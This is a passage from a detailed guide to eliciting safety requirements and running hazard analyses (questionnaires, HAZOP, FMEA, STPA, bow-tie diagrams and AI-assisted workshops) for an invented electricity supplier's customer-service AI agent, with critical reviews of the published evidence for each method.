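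A more worrying rule for elicitation is that when nobody knows the answer to a question, respondents must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since an unknown safeguard earns nothing, but it makes a system look safer when its risks are unknown. In the example above, unknown answers worth six points would cut the raw score from 90 to 84 and put the project in Level II with no safeguards. "Nobody knows" is often the most useful answer on a form, because it shows what the organisation needs to find out next. The supplier would benefit from keeping a separate list of such answers, whatever the scoring rule.

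The procedure around the form is better than the scoring. Departments complete the assessment at the start of design and again before the system goes live, so the final version describes what they built. The Secretariat recommends a team with several kinds of expertise, and departments must consult their lawyers at the concept stage. They also publish the final answers, which lets outsiders dispute them. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system used in processing claims gives a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and an impact level of 1, with no requirement for peer review or public notice. Comparing such scores over time is risky because officials have revised the questions and the scoring. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the team in charge of the tool calls it a work in progress.

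### Choosing questions by role, stage and earlier answers

The Canadian form has 106 questions, and the supplier's night-shift supervisor could answer perhaps five of them. A question bank labels each question with the role of the person who can answer it and the project stage when the answer is useful, so the supervisor can be asked only the relevant ones. A small, invented bank for the supplier might include these entries.

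| Stage | Role | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing the contract | Legal officer | Which of the developer's staff can read the chat logs? |
| During design | Call-centre worker | What words did customers use for medical equipment during the last power cut? |
| Before launch | Operations director | Who reads the agent's handovers during a storm? |
| Before launch | Night-shift supervisor | How many urgent handovers could you deal with in ten minutes? |
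| After launch | Risk officer | Which households received more than one refund this month? |

A question bank can also link general questions to detailed ones. The operations director might answer "yes" to "Can staff take over quickly in an emergency?", while the night-shift supervisor says that two handovers in ten minutes is the limit. Each answer seems harmless by itself, but comparing them reveals a hazard. Without the link, the director's "yes" would probably be accepted, since directors tend to make the final decision.

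Earlier answers can also determine which later questions are asked. The UK government consulted on a multiple-choice self-assessment called AIME, in which some answers let the respondent skip other questions in the same section. This shortens the form, but an early mistake can remove relevant questions. If the head of customer service wrongly answers that the agent does not affect vulnerable people, a form of this kind would drop any follow-up question about medical equipment.

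Jinnath and Zhao recommend a similar design for the EMNLP checklist, with sub-questions disabled once an author answers "no" to the parent question. This would remove the contradictions, but also the evidence that some of the "no" answers were wrong. Where lives are at stake, it seems better to ask everyone the detailed question and call respondents whose answers contradict each other.

### Questionnaires from lawmakers and industry bodies

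Some deployers have no choice about which questions to answer. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before certain high-risk systems go into use. The duty falls on public bodies, on private organisations that provide public services, and on firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The deployer has to set out:

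- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which kinds of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer then notifies the authority that supervises the market, using a template questionnaire that the Act requires the EU's AI Office to write. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for this class of high-risk system to 2 December 2027.

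A billing and refund agent would probably fall outside Article 27 even in the EU, because ordinary customer service is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The supplier could still usefully borrow the article's list of required contents for an assessment. It starts with the people affected, which the head of customer service got wrong on the Australian form, and it requires a description of specific risks instead of a "yes".

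MediaLaws' *Pre-deployment Questionnaire*, an unofficial form that draws on the AI Act, adds scores to questions of this kind. A team describes the system and the people it affects, then rates items from 1 to 10. Some answers suspend the assessment immediately, for example if nobody can stop the system or override its decisions, or if the team has no plan to test its performance. This avoids the weakness of Canada's total, because excellent data cannot make up for the lack of a way to stop the system.

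The ratings themselves are less convincing. A team that *can* stop its system may choose any number from 1 to 10 for that item and justify the choice in a comment box, so two careful teams with identical systems could easily end up several points apart. Usefully, the team completes a second questionnaire after launch and may not rely on what it wrote during design.

A questionnaire for American financial firms sorts whole organisations rather than individual systems. It is part of the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the U.S. Department of the Treasury describes as an adaptation of NIST's framework for the financial sector. *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, an alert from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, dates the framework's release to 19 February 2026. More than 100 financial organisations helped develop the framework, and the Cyber Risk Institute,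 a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, publishes it.

KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), by contributors to the framework, explains the procedure. A firm compares its practices with sets of statements on six subjects: the business impact of AI, governance, how the firm deploys AI, its use of other companies' AI, its goals, and how sensitive and critical its data is. The closest match puts the firm in one of four stages of AI adoption: Initial, Minimal, Evolving or Embedded. The stage determines how many control objectives apply, from 21 at the Initial stage to 230 at the Embedded stage. A control objective is a policy, process or operational step that reduces a risk.

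This spares a small credit union from reading 230 entries about technology it does not have. But the stages mostly reflect how widely a firm uses AI, which is a poor guide to how much harm one system could do. A bank whose only AI system is a refund agent like the supplier's could honestly rule out the two lowest stages, because the Minimal stage is for AI that does not face customers or handle sensitive data. The Embedded stage includes autonomous decisions with sensitive data, which fits the agent, but it also describes AI integrated throughout the business, which does not fit the bank. The bank would have to choose between two stages that each fit imperfectly, and the lower one means less work. KPMG notes that the framework is not a risk assessment, so the bank would still have to find out what could go wrong with its agent.

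### Asking people to write the requirements

All these forms start from somebody else's list of concerns. An open questionnaire gives respondents more room to raise their own, as a study of ordinary software illustrates. In *The EVerest Dataset for Secure Software Engineering*, Corallo, Grupp and colleagues (2026) set out to collect the security requirements for EVerest, open-source software for electric vehicle charging stations. Its developers had never written these requirements down.

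Because respondents might not be security experts, the researchers organised the questionnaire around four aims: confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it correct), availability (keeping the service running) and authentication (checking who somebody is). Each aim had its own section, with a standard definition, some prompts about charging stations and an example requirement. A final section was for anything that fitted none of the four. Two doctoral researchers tested the form before the team sent it to the project's mailing list and announced it at two community meetings.

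Seven people replied, from a project that had roughly 40 contributors in mid-2024. They wrote 67 requirements. The researchers removed answers that were too general, had nothing to do with security or merely repeated the form's own examples, which left 57. Of these, 25 were about confidentiality and only eight about integrity, and five fitted none of the four categories. (Two requirements had more than one label.)

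One form produced 57 usable requirements from seven people, which is a good result. However, the requirements were too vague to build from and did not specify which part of the software had to do what. The researchers therefore interviewed four EVerest developers for about 90 minutes each and had them rewrite a selection of the requirements, naming the components responsible. This produced 93 statements with more detail, and 84 remained after a check that each was a requirement. One was that the software should not store authentication tokens in plain text in log files. The code was doing this, and the project's maintainers fixed it after the researchers told them.

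The respondents were familiar with the software, and four of the seven worked outside the company that started it. The supplier's call-centre staff don't know how the agent works, so their answers would probably need even more rewriting, but the form's design would suit them. The sections could cover harm to health, loss of money, loss of privacy and unfair treatment, each with a plain definition and one example. To discourage copying, the examples could come from another industry, such as hotels. The section for everything else should stay. It would have been easy to leave out in EVerest, and the debt adviser's point about customers who abandon their refunds might not fit under any other heading.

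### Letting a language model draft the answers

Long forms take time, so organisations may be tempted to have a language model complete them. *Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a system that IBM researchers built for this, using the example of a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and gives advice. The system works in five steps.

1. The user describes the purpose in a few sentences. The chatbot will sort patients by urgency, taking account of their medical history and present condition, and make recommendations.
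2. A language model drafts answers to a compliance questionnaire. The questions include what kind of task the system performs, what information goes into it, and whether that includes personal information. The prompt contains worked examples with reasoning.
3. The user reads the draft and confirms or changes the type of task. For the chatbot, the suggested task is "generation", meaning that it writes new text.
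4. A language model links the answers to risks in a standard catalogue, judges whether each answer makes a risk better or worse, and rates its severity as high, medium or low.
5. The software recommends a model for the job, based on test results for the relevant risks. Once the user has confirmed the choice, it produces a report with suggested safeguards.

Daly and colleagues tested the questionnaire step on 42 invented descriptions written by a language model. They compared the drafted answers with ones that people had checked and found that the drafts were often wrong.

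| Type of question | Correct without examples in the prompt | Correct with examples | Correct with a choice of suggested answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 40% | 73% | 91.5% |
| Yes or no | 60% | 81% | not tested |
| Free text | 73% | 81% | 90.5% |

If each answer had an 81% chance of being correct and errors were independent, all seven answers on a checklist like Australia's would be correct only about 23% of the time. The figures in the last column depend on a person picking the right suggestion, and the evaluation used invented cases instead of real deployers. However, the researchers used a small model from 2024, and current models would almost certainly make fewer mistakes.

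The main problem is that a short description leaves out most of what matters, and a better model would not solve it. In the description of the medical chatbot, recommendations go "to the patient or healthcare provider". A mistake may do little harm if a nurse reads the advice first, but it could be fatal if a patient with chest pain reads it alone at home. Any drafted answer about human oversight rests on a guess about which of these the hospital intends, and readers cannot tell a fluent guess from an answer that somebody knows to be true.

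The severity ratings can hide gaps in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, the model rates a privacy risk as "medium" but adds that it has no details about the personal information or the context, which could make the risk more serious. A busy reader will remember the "medium" rating, but "unknown" would have been more accurate and might have prompted someone to find the missing details.

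The catalogue of risks also has gaps. For the medical chatbot, Daly and colleagues pick out "toxic output", meaning offensive or harmful language. A doctor would probably worry first that the chatbot might mistake a heart attack for indigestion. General catalogues list risks that many AI systems share, so they are useful as reminders about privacy or bias but little help in working out what could go wrong in a particular clinic or during a particular power cut.

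The user's confirmation is supposed to catch such errors, but in this scenario the users are AI developers, who later show the report to their non-technical colleagues. The developers can tell whether "generation" is the right label but are less likely to know what patients do with the advice. A mistake they miss may also spread, because the system stores results for audits and future recommendations, according to a later description by Daly, Tirupathi and colleagues (2025).

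The supplier could still use a language model to save time if each respondent answered first, without seeing a draft. The model would then compare the nine sets of answers, list the contradictions, and mark every question that nobody had answered from direct knowledge. One contradiction might be that the head of customer service ticked "no" for vulnerable people while a new call-centre worker wrote about "Dad's breathing machine". Someone at the supplier would then have to talk to both of them.

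## Interviews, hazard analysis and workshops

Talking to people is the most common way to find out what an AI system should do. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of people who build software with machine-learning components, which received 188 complete responses from 25 countries between January and April 2022. Of the 171 people who answered a question about elicitation, about 56% had used interviews, 44% prototypes, 43% scenarios, 43% workshops and 37% observation. Respondents could choose more than one method.

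The researchers recruited through partner companies and social media, so the sample may not represent the industry. Even a random sample of 171 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, far wider than the intervals of under half a point that the paper reports. Interviews probably rank first, but the survey can't reliably order the next three. The survey closed before ChatGPT came out, and few respondents were probably building agents that talk to customers and pay out money.

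Only 29% of respondents counted elicitation and analysis among the hardest parts of defining requirements, compared with 67% for managing customers' expectations. Yet *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024), the fuller report of the same survey, also records practitioners' complaints about unclear goals, poor understanding of the business and customers who barely engaged. Those complaints could mean that elicitation went badly without anyone noticing. Requirements engineers handled requirements in only 11% of cases, and project leaders and data scientists did most of the work.

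### Interviews and simulations

The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements*, guidance for healthcare, suggests using interviews or simulations twice: first to draw out safety requirements from staff, and later to check whether a design meets them. Its example is a pump that gives drugs autonomously to patients in intensive care. Talking to clinicians might produce requirements such as these:

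- Clinicians keep up their core skills, so that they can take over if the pump fails.
- Their training covers the limitations of AI and the danger of relying on it too much.
- They can override the pump.
- Alerts show what the pump is doing without overloading staff.
- The hospital introduces the pump gradually, starting in low-risk areas.

Clinicians then try a prototype and comment on how far it satisfies the list. York considers this approach particularly suitable for training and human-machine interaction, but warns against relying on it alone. The guidance doesn't include how many clinicians took part or what they missed, so it illustrates the procedure without showing how well it works.

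The electricity supplier could do the same with its night-shift supervisor, who said on the questionnaire that two urgent handovers in ten minutes was the limit. In a simulation, the project team would send five to a prototype screen and watch how the supervisor handled them. The supervisor might cope with four, or might open them in order of arrival because the screen doesn't show whose battery is about to run out, a problem few people would think to mention in an interview.

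But somebody still has to decide what to simulate. Safety engineers have several procedures for working through a system's possible failures one at a time, and these can be used to choose the questions for the simulation.

### Guide words

Companies in the process industries, such as chemicals, have used the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, since the 1970s. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is an international guide to the method. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe a typical session:

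1. Someone who knows the design explains what one part of the process should do.
2. The team combines this intention with a guide word to get a deviation. "More" and "flow" give too much flow.
3. The team discusses what could cause the deviation and what would follow from it.
4. They check whether existing safeguards are good enough.
5. If not, they record the problem and name a person to deal with it. They usually leave the solution for later, because the meeting is for finding problems.
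6. They take the next guide word, and when those run out, the next part of the process.

The main input is an accurate, up-to-date description of the process, usually a diagram. A team has about five to eight people, including future operators, an independent chair experienced in the method, and at least one person who can approve expensive changes. Sessions should last no more than half a day because the work becomes tedious. The output is a set of minutes listing each deviation with its causes, consequences, safeguards and actions. The Department recommends recording safeguards even where no action is needed, so that no one later removes one without knowing its purpose.

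Some combinations are useful partly because they sound absurd. In the Department's invented refinery, the team applies "reverse flow" to a condenser. Nobody would run a condenser backwards on purpose, but as it cools after a shutdown it could suck in air, which could form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapour at the next start.

The supplier's agent should pay a customer the amount owed, once, into the account used to pay the bill. It should also pass every conversation that mentions medical equipment to a member of staff within two minutes. The table applies the Department's seven basic guide words, plus "early" and "late", to both actions, with invented answers. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), which adapts the method to systems with learned components, also lists "early".

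| Guide word | Refund | Handover of a medical conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent promises a refund, but the payment system rejects it. | The queue software is down and nobody receives the handover. |
| More | The agent pays £180 for an £18 overcharge. | The agent hands over every mention of a "machine", including washing machines, and staff stop hurrying. |
| Less | The agent refunds one month of a three-month overcharge. | The agent hands over ventilators but not insulin fridges. |
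| As well as | The agent also cancels the customer's direct debit. | The agent keeps replying after the handover, and the family gets conflicting advice. |
| Part of | The agent pays the refund but leaves the wrong price on the account. | Staff receive the conversation without a phone number. |
| Reverse | The agent charges the customer £40 instead of paying it. | A worker closes the handover by mistake, and the agent resumes with a question about the bill. |
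| Other than | The money goes to a thief's account. | The conversation goes to the debt-collection team. |
| Early | The agent pays before the meter reading arrives, and the supplier has to ask for the money back. | The agent hands over after one word, before the customer has given an address. |
| Late | The refund arrives after the customer's rent payment has bounced. | The agent finishes its identity checks first. |

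Most of these were missing from the nine respondents' list. The "reverse" handover is especially hard to think of unprompted, because most people would assume a conversation stays with staff once it reaches them.

The work grows quickly, however. Two actions and nine guide words give 18 deviations, but an agent with 30 actions, each with five properties such as amount and destination, would give 1,350. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes this problem and adds that no systematic way exists to adapt the guide words to a new field. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that success depends on the leader's skill and the team's knowledge, and that the method needs modifying for hazards outside process plants.

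A HAZOP also starts from the intended behaviour, which may itself be wrong. If the supplier has decided that an electric wheelchair isn't medical equipment, an agent that ignores wheelchairs is behaving as intended, so a search for deviations won't find the problem.

### Failure modes and their scores

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts with the ways in which each part of a system or step in a process can fail. The input is a list or flowchart of those parts or steps. For each failure, the team identifies the effects and causes, then gives three scores, usually from 1 to 10: severity (*S*), probability of occurrence (*O*) and difficulty of detection (*D*). Multiplying them gives the risk priority number:

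RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

The team then recommends actions, normally starting with the highest numbers. Managers tend to like the resulting ranked list because it shows them where to spend money first.

The ranking can be badly wrong. Suppose the supplier's team scores repeated refunds to one household at 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection, for an RPN of 192. It scores a missed ventilator at 10 for severity, 2 for probability and 9 for detection, for an RPN of 180. The team would then deal with the refunds before the missed ventilator, which could kill someone.

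Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that the scores shouldn't be multiplied because they only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. Multiplying also gives the same one-point increase in severity very different weights. Raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points if probability and detection both score 8, but raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 24 if they score 3 and 8. The supplier could avoid the worst of these problems by first dealing with every failure that might kill someone, whatever its RPN.

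Shebl and her colleagues also made a rare check of an FMEA against real events. Two teams at English hospitals analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared the results with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine of the incidents were of kinds the teams had not listed, although they had mapped the main steps correctly. Seven of the nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. The first guide word in a HAZOP, "no", would probably have prompted the teams to list missed doses.

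The incident database is an imperfect measure because staff don't report everything. Better attendance might also have helped, since 56 of the 70 people invited to join the teams didn't take part. Still, Shebl and colleagues reasonably conclude that teams need sources of information beyond their own experience. For the supplier, those would include complaints and recordings of calls during past power cuts.

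FMEA has another limitation for AI agents. The New South Wales Department of Planning notes that the method finds single failures but is poor at finding combinations of them, and that it doesn't usually consider human operators specifically. A storm that causes a rush of medical messages just as staff leave for emergency duties is one such combination.

### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. An accident can happen even when every component works as designed, for example because a controller acts on out-of-date information. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2019) lists human confusion, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems among the causes of accidents that STPA can help to anticipate.

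*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, giving the treatment as the reason. It read the calendar and sent the email successfully, so a search for broken components would find nothing.

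The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out a hazard analysis in four steps. Analysts work from a basic idea of who controls what, so they can start before the design is complete.

1. **Define losses and hazards.** Analysts ask people with a stake in the system what they value, and turn each answer into a loss, such as death or money paid out wrongly. They then identify the states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The handbook advises keeping to about seven to ten hazards at this stage.
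2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what gives commands, what they control, and what feedback they receive.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** For each command, analysts look for situations in which it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. **Explain how each could happen.** The resulting "loss scenarios" may involve wrong feedback, a bad design, or a correct command that nobody carries out.

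The output is a set of constraints on behaviour, each of which analysts can trace back to a hazard and a loss.

In a control loop for the supplier, the agent is the controller and the customer's case is what it controls. Its commands are to pay a refund and to hand over a conversation, and it receives feedback from the customer's messages, account records and payment confirmations. Drawing this loop already reveals a gap, because the agent gets no signal when staff open a handover. It could assure a family that help is coming when no one has read the conversation.

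| How the command is unsafe | Refund | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | The agent doesn't pay a refund when the customer's prepayment meter is about to run out of credit. | The agent doesn't hand over when the customer asks only about the power cut, but the account lists a ventilator. |
| Given | The agent pays when the household has already had a refund for the same fault. | The agent hands over a routine question when five urgent conversations are waiting. |
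| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before checking a change of bank details made that morning. | The agent hands over after ten minutes of troubleshooting, when the ventilator's battery is low. |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Not applicable, because a refund is a single payment. | The agent withdraws the handover when the customer stops replying during a power cut. |

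The first refund entry shows that the supplier should treat refunds as a safety risk as well as a financial risk with a limit of £200. A customer with a prepayment meter who is wrongly refused £40 may lose their electricity, and with it the use of any medical equipment.

For the last handover entry, step 4 might show that the software ends a conversation after ten minutes of silence because its designers assumed that people who stop replying no longer need help. But a customer in a power cut may still need help and be unable to reply, because their broadband is probably off and their phone may be dead.

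According to the handbook, analysts should list an unsafe command even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work. This is useful because the IBM developers Lee and colleagues interviewed tended to rank a risk lower when they trusted their safeguards.

Even if the four categories of unsafe command are provably complete, as Leveson and Thomas say, the situations analysts put in them depend on what the analysts know. Someone who has never been through a long power cut might not think of the dead router. STPA also doesn't estimate likelihood, so the supplier would need another way to decide which scenarios to deal with first.

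### Bow-tie diagrams

To draw a bow-tie diagram, as the IBM developers did in their interviews, a team writes one dangerous event in the middle, with possible causes on the left and possible consequences on the right. Lines join each cause to the event and the event to each consequence. The team then adds barriers to these lines. Those on the left should prevent the event, and those on the right should limit the harm. More detailed versions also show what could weaken a barrier.

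The supplier might put "the agent has an urgent medical message and no member of staff knows" in the middle. One cause would be a customer who writes "breathing machine", and the barrier would be a list of everyday terms. Another would be a failure of the queue software, and the barrier would be an alarm to the night-shift supervisor. On the right, the family might wait until the battery runs out. The barriers there could be an automatic message with an emergency number, and a supervisor who checks every 15 minutes for all conversations about power cuts.

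A bow-tie diagram fits on a page, and a director can understand it without training, but it can make the supplier look safer than it is. The alarm and the 15-minute check appear as separate barriers, but both fail if the supervisor is busy with another family, so the team has to ask who or what each barrier depends on. A bow-tie is also a poor way to discover hazards, because the team has to choose the central event before drawing the diagram.

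### First impressions from machine-learning practitioners

Most experience with these methods comes from aircraft, factories and hospitals. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies between June and August 2022 to find out whether the methods might suit machine learning. All of the practitioners assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of AI, and only two were engineers. The interviewer explained FMEA using a car tyre and STPA using a new surgical technique, taking about five minutes for each, then discussed each method for ten minutes.

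The practitioners strongly agreed that both methods would give useful structure to work that was often improvised. Many found FMEA's ordered steps familiar, but noticed that it has no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system. They liked that STPA starts with people and what they value. One ethicist objected that its diagrams would have to use crude proxies for social life.

Practical objections were stronger. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person. Others pointed out that product teams are rewarded for launching, and wanted evidence that STPA worked before investing in it. One researcher doubted that anyone could score the likelihood of social harms, since nobody knows whether a given harm is 10% or 90% likely.

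The practitioners had no background in safety engineering and only ten minutes to get to know the methods, so their reactions are weak evidence of how well the methods work. But one of their concerns, how anyone could analyse a general-purpose model with no defined use, should matter less to a deployer. The electricity supplier has a defined use, a known group of customers and a single call centre, so it can draw a control loop that the model's developer couldn't.

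Rismani and colleagues also point out that neither method can determine whether a system should exist. The supplier's analysts could spend a week improving the handover and never ask whether an AI agent should answer messages during power cuts.

### Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping

Workshops can raise broader questions of this kind. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested two structured methods, chosen from a list of 30, for finding an AI system's benefits and risks and ways to reduce the risks.

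In a Futures Wheel, the team writes a development in the centre of a page and asks what would happen next. Consequences that everyone finds plausible go in the first ring. The team then asks what would follow from those, and continues for three rings. The supplier might start with "the agent answers nearly all messages at night". The first ring could include fewer night staff, the second a loss of experience with emergencies, and the third a storm in which the agent fails and nobody on duty knows what to do. A study of individual refunds and handovers would probably miss this risk.

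In Empathy Mapping, the team picks a person affected by the system and writes down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. For example, the daughter of the man on a ventilator sees a dark house and hears the ventilator's alarm, but she may type only "when will the power be back?". The supplier's requirement would not cover her conversation, because she doesn't mention medical equipment.

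Govers and colleagues compared these methods with free-form brainstorming on a blank canvas. In all three, participants produced ideas, sorted and grouped them, and then proposed ways to reduce the risks.

#### How the researchers designed the AI help

The researchers first held five workshops with 28 people to design an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each workshop lasted 105 minutes, and the teams discussed a chatbot that offers companionship and emotional support. An early version of the assistant contributed ideas unprompted every five to seven minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version responded only on request, and could give hints, refine and group ideas, and find real incidents involving similar systems.

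Another 54 people took part in ten evaluation workshops. Six were about the companion chatbot and tested the three methods with and without AI. The structured methods did clearly better than the blank canvas, so the researchers dropped the blank canvas from the other four workshops, which were about a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. Five raters from a pool of 90 people who worked in law or AI engineering scored each idea.

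| Result | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney, with AI | Kidney, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits listed | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations listed | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Plausibility of risks (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity of risks (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Uniqueness of risks to this use (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
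| Effectiveness of mitigations (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.40 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Participants' anxiety (1–5) | 1.77 | 2.47 | 2.71 | 2.81 |
| Participants' confidence in assessing risk (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.03 | 1.77 | 2.00 |

For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 48% more ideas, and their ideas scored significantly higher on six of eight measures of quality. The two exceptions were uniqueness and novelty. For the kidney system, the significant improvements were in how specific the risks were to that use and how effective the mitigations were. (The paper gives the increase in kidney ideas as 22%, but its own counts, 138 against 98, make it 41%.)

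The gains look smaller if the aim is to find hazards, because most of the extra ideas were benefits and mitigations. AI help increased the number of risks identified by 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system, and raised the average plausibility of the chatbot risks by only 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The researchers also noticed that the risks people thought of themselves were more often about society and the long term, while most of those the AI suggested were about the model's capabilities.

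The ten workshops covered ten combinations of topic, method and AI help, so each combination had one team. The chatbot comparison is therefore between three teams and three others, and the kidney comparison is between two teams and two others. One well-informed or talkative participant could account for much of any difference.

Govers and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions. This is plausible, but they didn't test a team of transplant doctors, and they didn't require participants or raters to have medical knowledge. The kidney result may show what happens when AI assists people outside their field, rather than a limit of AI in specialised work. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models.

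The fall in anxiety among the chatbot teams is not clearly a good sign, because these participants also became more willing to recommend the chatbot although nobody had made it safer. If the supplier's staff leave a workshop feeling calmer about the agent, they could have found good safeguards or simply been reassured by a long list of mitigations.

#### When the AI should step in

The researchers advise using less AI early and more later. While people are producing ideas, the AI should check facts and offer hints on request, and step in only if the team is stuck, fixed on one idea or silent for a long time. Once people start sorting the ideas, it can group them, spot duplicates and point out neglected themes. At the final stage, it can propose specific solutions. Throughout, it can do tedious jobs such as note-taking, which participants were glad to give up.

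The main argument for this order is that people come to understand a system's consequences by working them out themselves. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI, and one participant said that nobody in the group wanted to use it before they had come up with their own ideas. But the advice for the final stage has a weakness, because another participant noticed that team members under time pressure became "less critical of what the tool said". The supplier would do better to end the session on time and review the AI's proposals the next day.

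### Cost, coverage and repeatability

The costs in this table are rough, invented estimates for the supplier's agent.

| Procedure | Cost in working days | Hazards it finds well | What the results depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and simulations | 3 | Problems in daily work that only certain staff or customers know about | The questions and situations that the interviewer chooses |
| HAZOP | 6 | Departures from intended behaviour, including odd ones | The leader, the guide words and the description of the process |
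| FMEA | 4 | Single failures in a known series of steps | The team's experience and its scores |
| STPA | 7 | Missing feedback, bad timing and conflicts between people and software | The control structure that the analyst draws |
| Bow-tie diagram | 1 for each event | Gaps in the safeguards against a known hazard | The event that the team puts in the middle |
| Futures Wheel or Empathy Mapping | 2 | Long-term effects, and the circumstances of people affected | Who is in the room |

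A procedure is repeatable if different analysts get the same results when they apply it to the same system. Most of the evidence concerns FMEA scores in radiotherapy, and it is mixed. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, raters at a British centre scored 34 possible failures. For half of them, scores for severity, occurrence or detectability varied by more than five points. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, a corrupted spreadsheet for calculating treatment times ranked first at one institution and 15th at the other. The second institution made extra checks on treatment times, which may explain part of the gap, although raters were supposed to ignore such checks when scoring. By contrast, *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* found generally good agreement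 between two groups of raters, even though one had much less training. Their risk scores were statistically different in only 5% of cases.

Agreeing on scores is also easier than identifying the same failures. At the British centre, a facilitator had written the list of failures before the initial scoring, so the scoring didn't test whether two teams would find the same ones. When the group met to discuss the list, it removed two failures and added four.

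For STPA, *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) observes that analysts with different perspectives draw different control structures, which strongly affects the rest of the analysis. The paper reports that a standard template for the structure and a minimum list of things to check guided its own analysis, but it didn't compare independent analysts. A deployer could have two people draw the control structure separately and then discuss the differences.

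Direct comparisons between methods are scarce. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) had participants analyse safety-critical software. Those using STPA scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those using FMEA but took 22 minutes longer on average, and found the method about as easy to understand. An extra 22 minutes is trivial when a system could kill someone, but a full analysis takes far longer, and the experiment didn't cover deployments such as an AI agent in a call centre.

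Language models could reduce the labour, but they add hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. If the supplier uses such a tool, it should provide the control loop that staff have already drawn and have someone from the call centre read the results.

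The biggest gap in the evidence is that none of these studies followed organisations that deployed AI agents to see whether the hazards they had listed were the ones that later occurred. Shebl and colleagues' comparison with hospital incidents came closest, and FMEA did poorly in it. The supplier could easily make the same check. Before launch, it would date and keep the list of hazards from each procedure. After three months, someone outside the project would go through the complaints and near misses and count how many were on each list and how many were on none.

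## Turning answers into requirements that can be tested

After the interviews and workshops, the electricity supplier has a long list of hazards, along with statements such as "customers with medical equipment must reach a person". Nobody at the supplier would disagree with that statement, but a developer couldn't build to it because it doesn't specify what counts as medical equipment or how soon the customer must reach someone. No test could show that the agent had broken it, either, since even a customer who waits three hours eventually reaches a person.

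### From a worry to a test

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for linking a system's hazards to tests of its machine-learning component. It treats an accident as a chain in which a wrong output from the model causes the software around it to fail, then the whole system, resulting in a hazard. The method derives requirements in the reverse order, from the hazard back to the model.

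AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as its input, including the acceptable level of risk, so somebody has to elicit those first. In the first of its six stages, engineers decide which part of each requirement the machine-learning component must meet, and word that part without mentioning any technology. In the second, they translate it into something they can measure in the model's output. The other four stages cover data, training, verification and deployment.

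In one of the guide's examples, a self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions. The guide turns this into two performance requirements for the model. It must detect any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and place the specified feature within five pixels of its true position. Two robustness requirements are that the model must still work across a defined range of lighting and whatever the person's pose.

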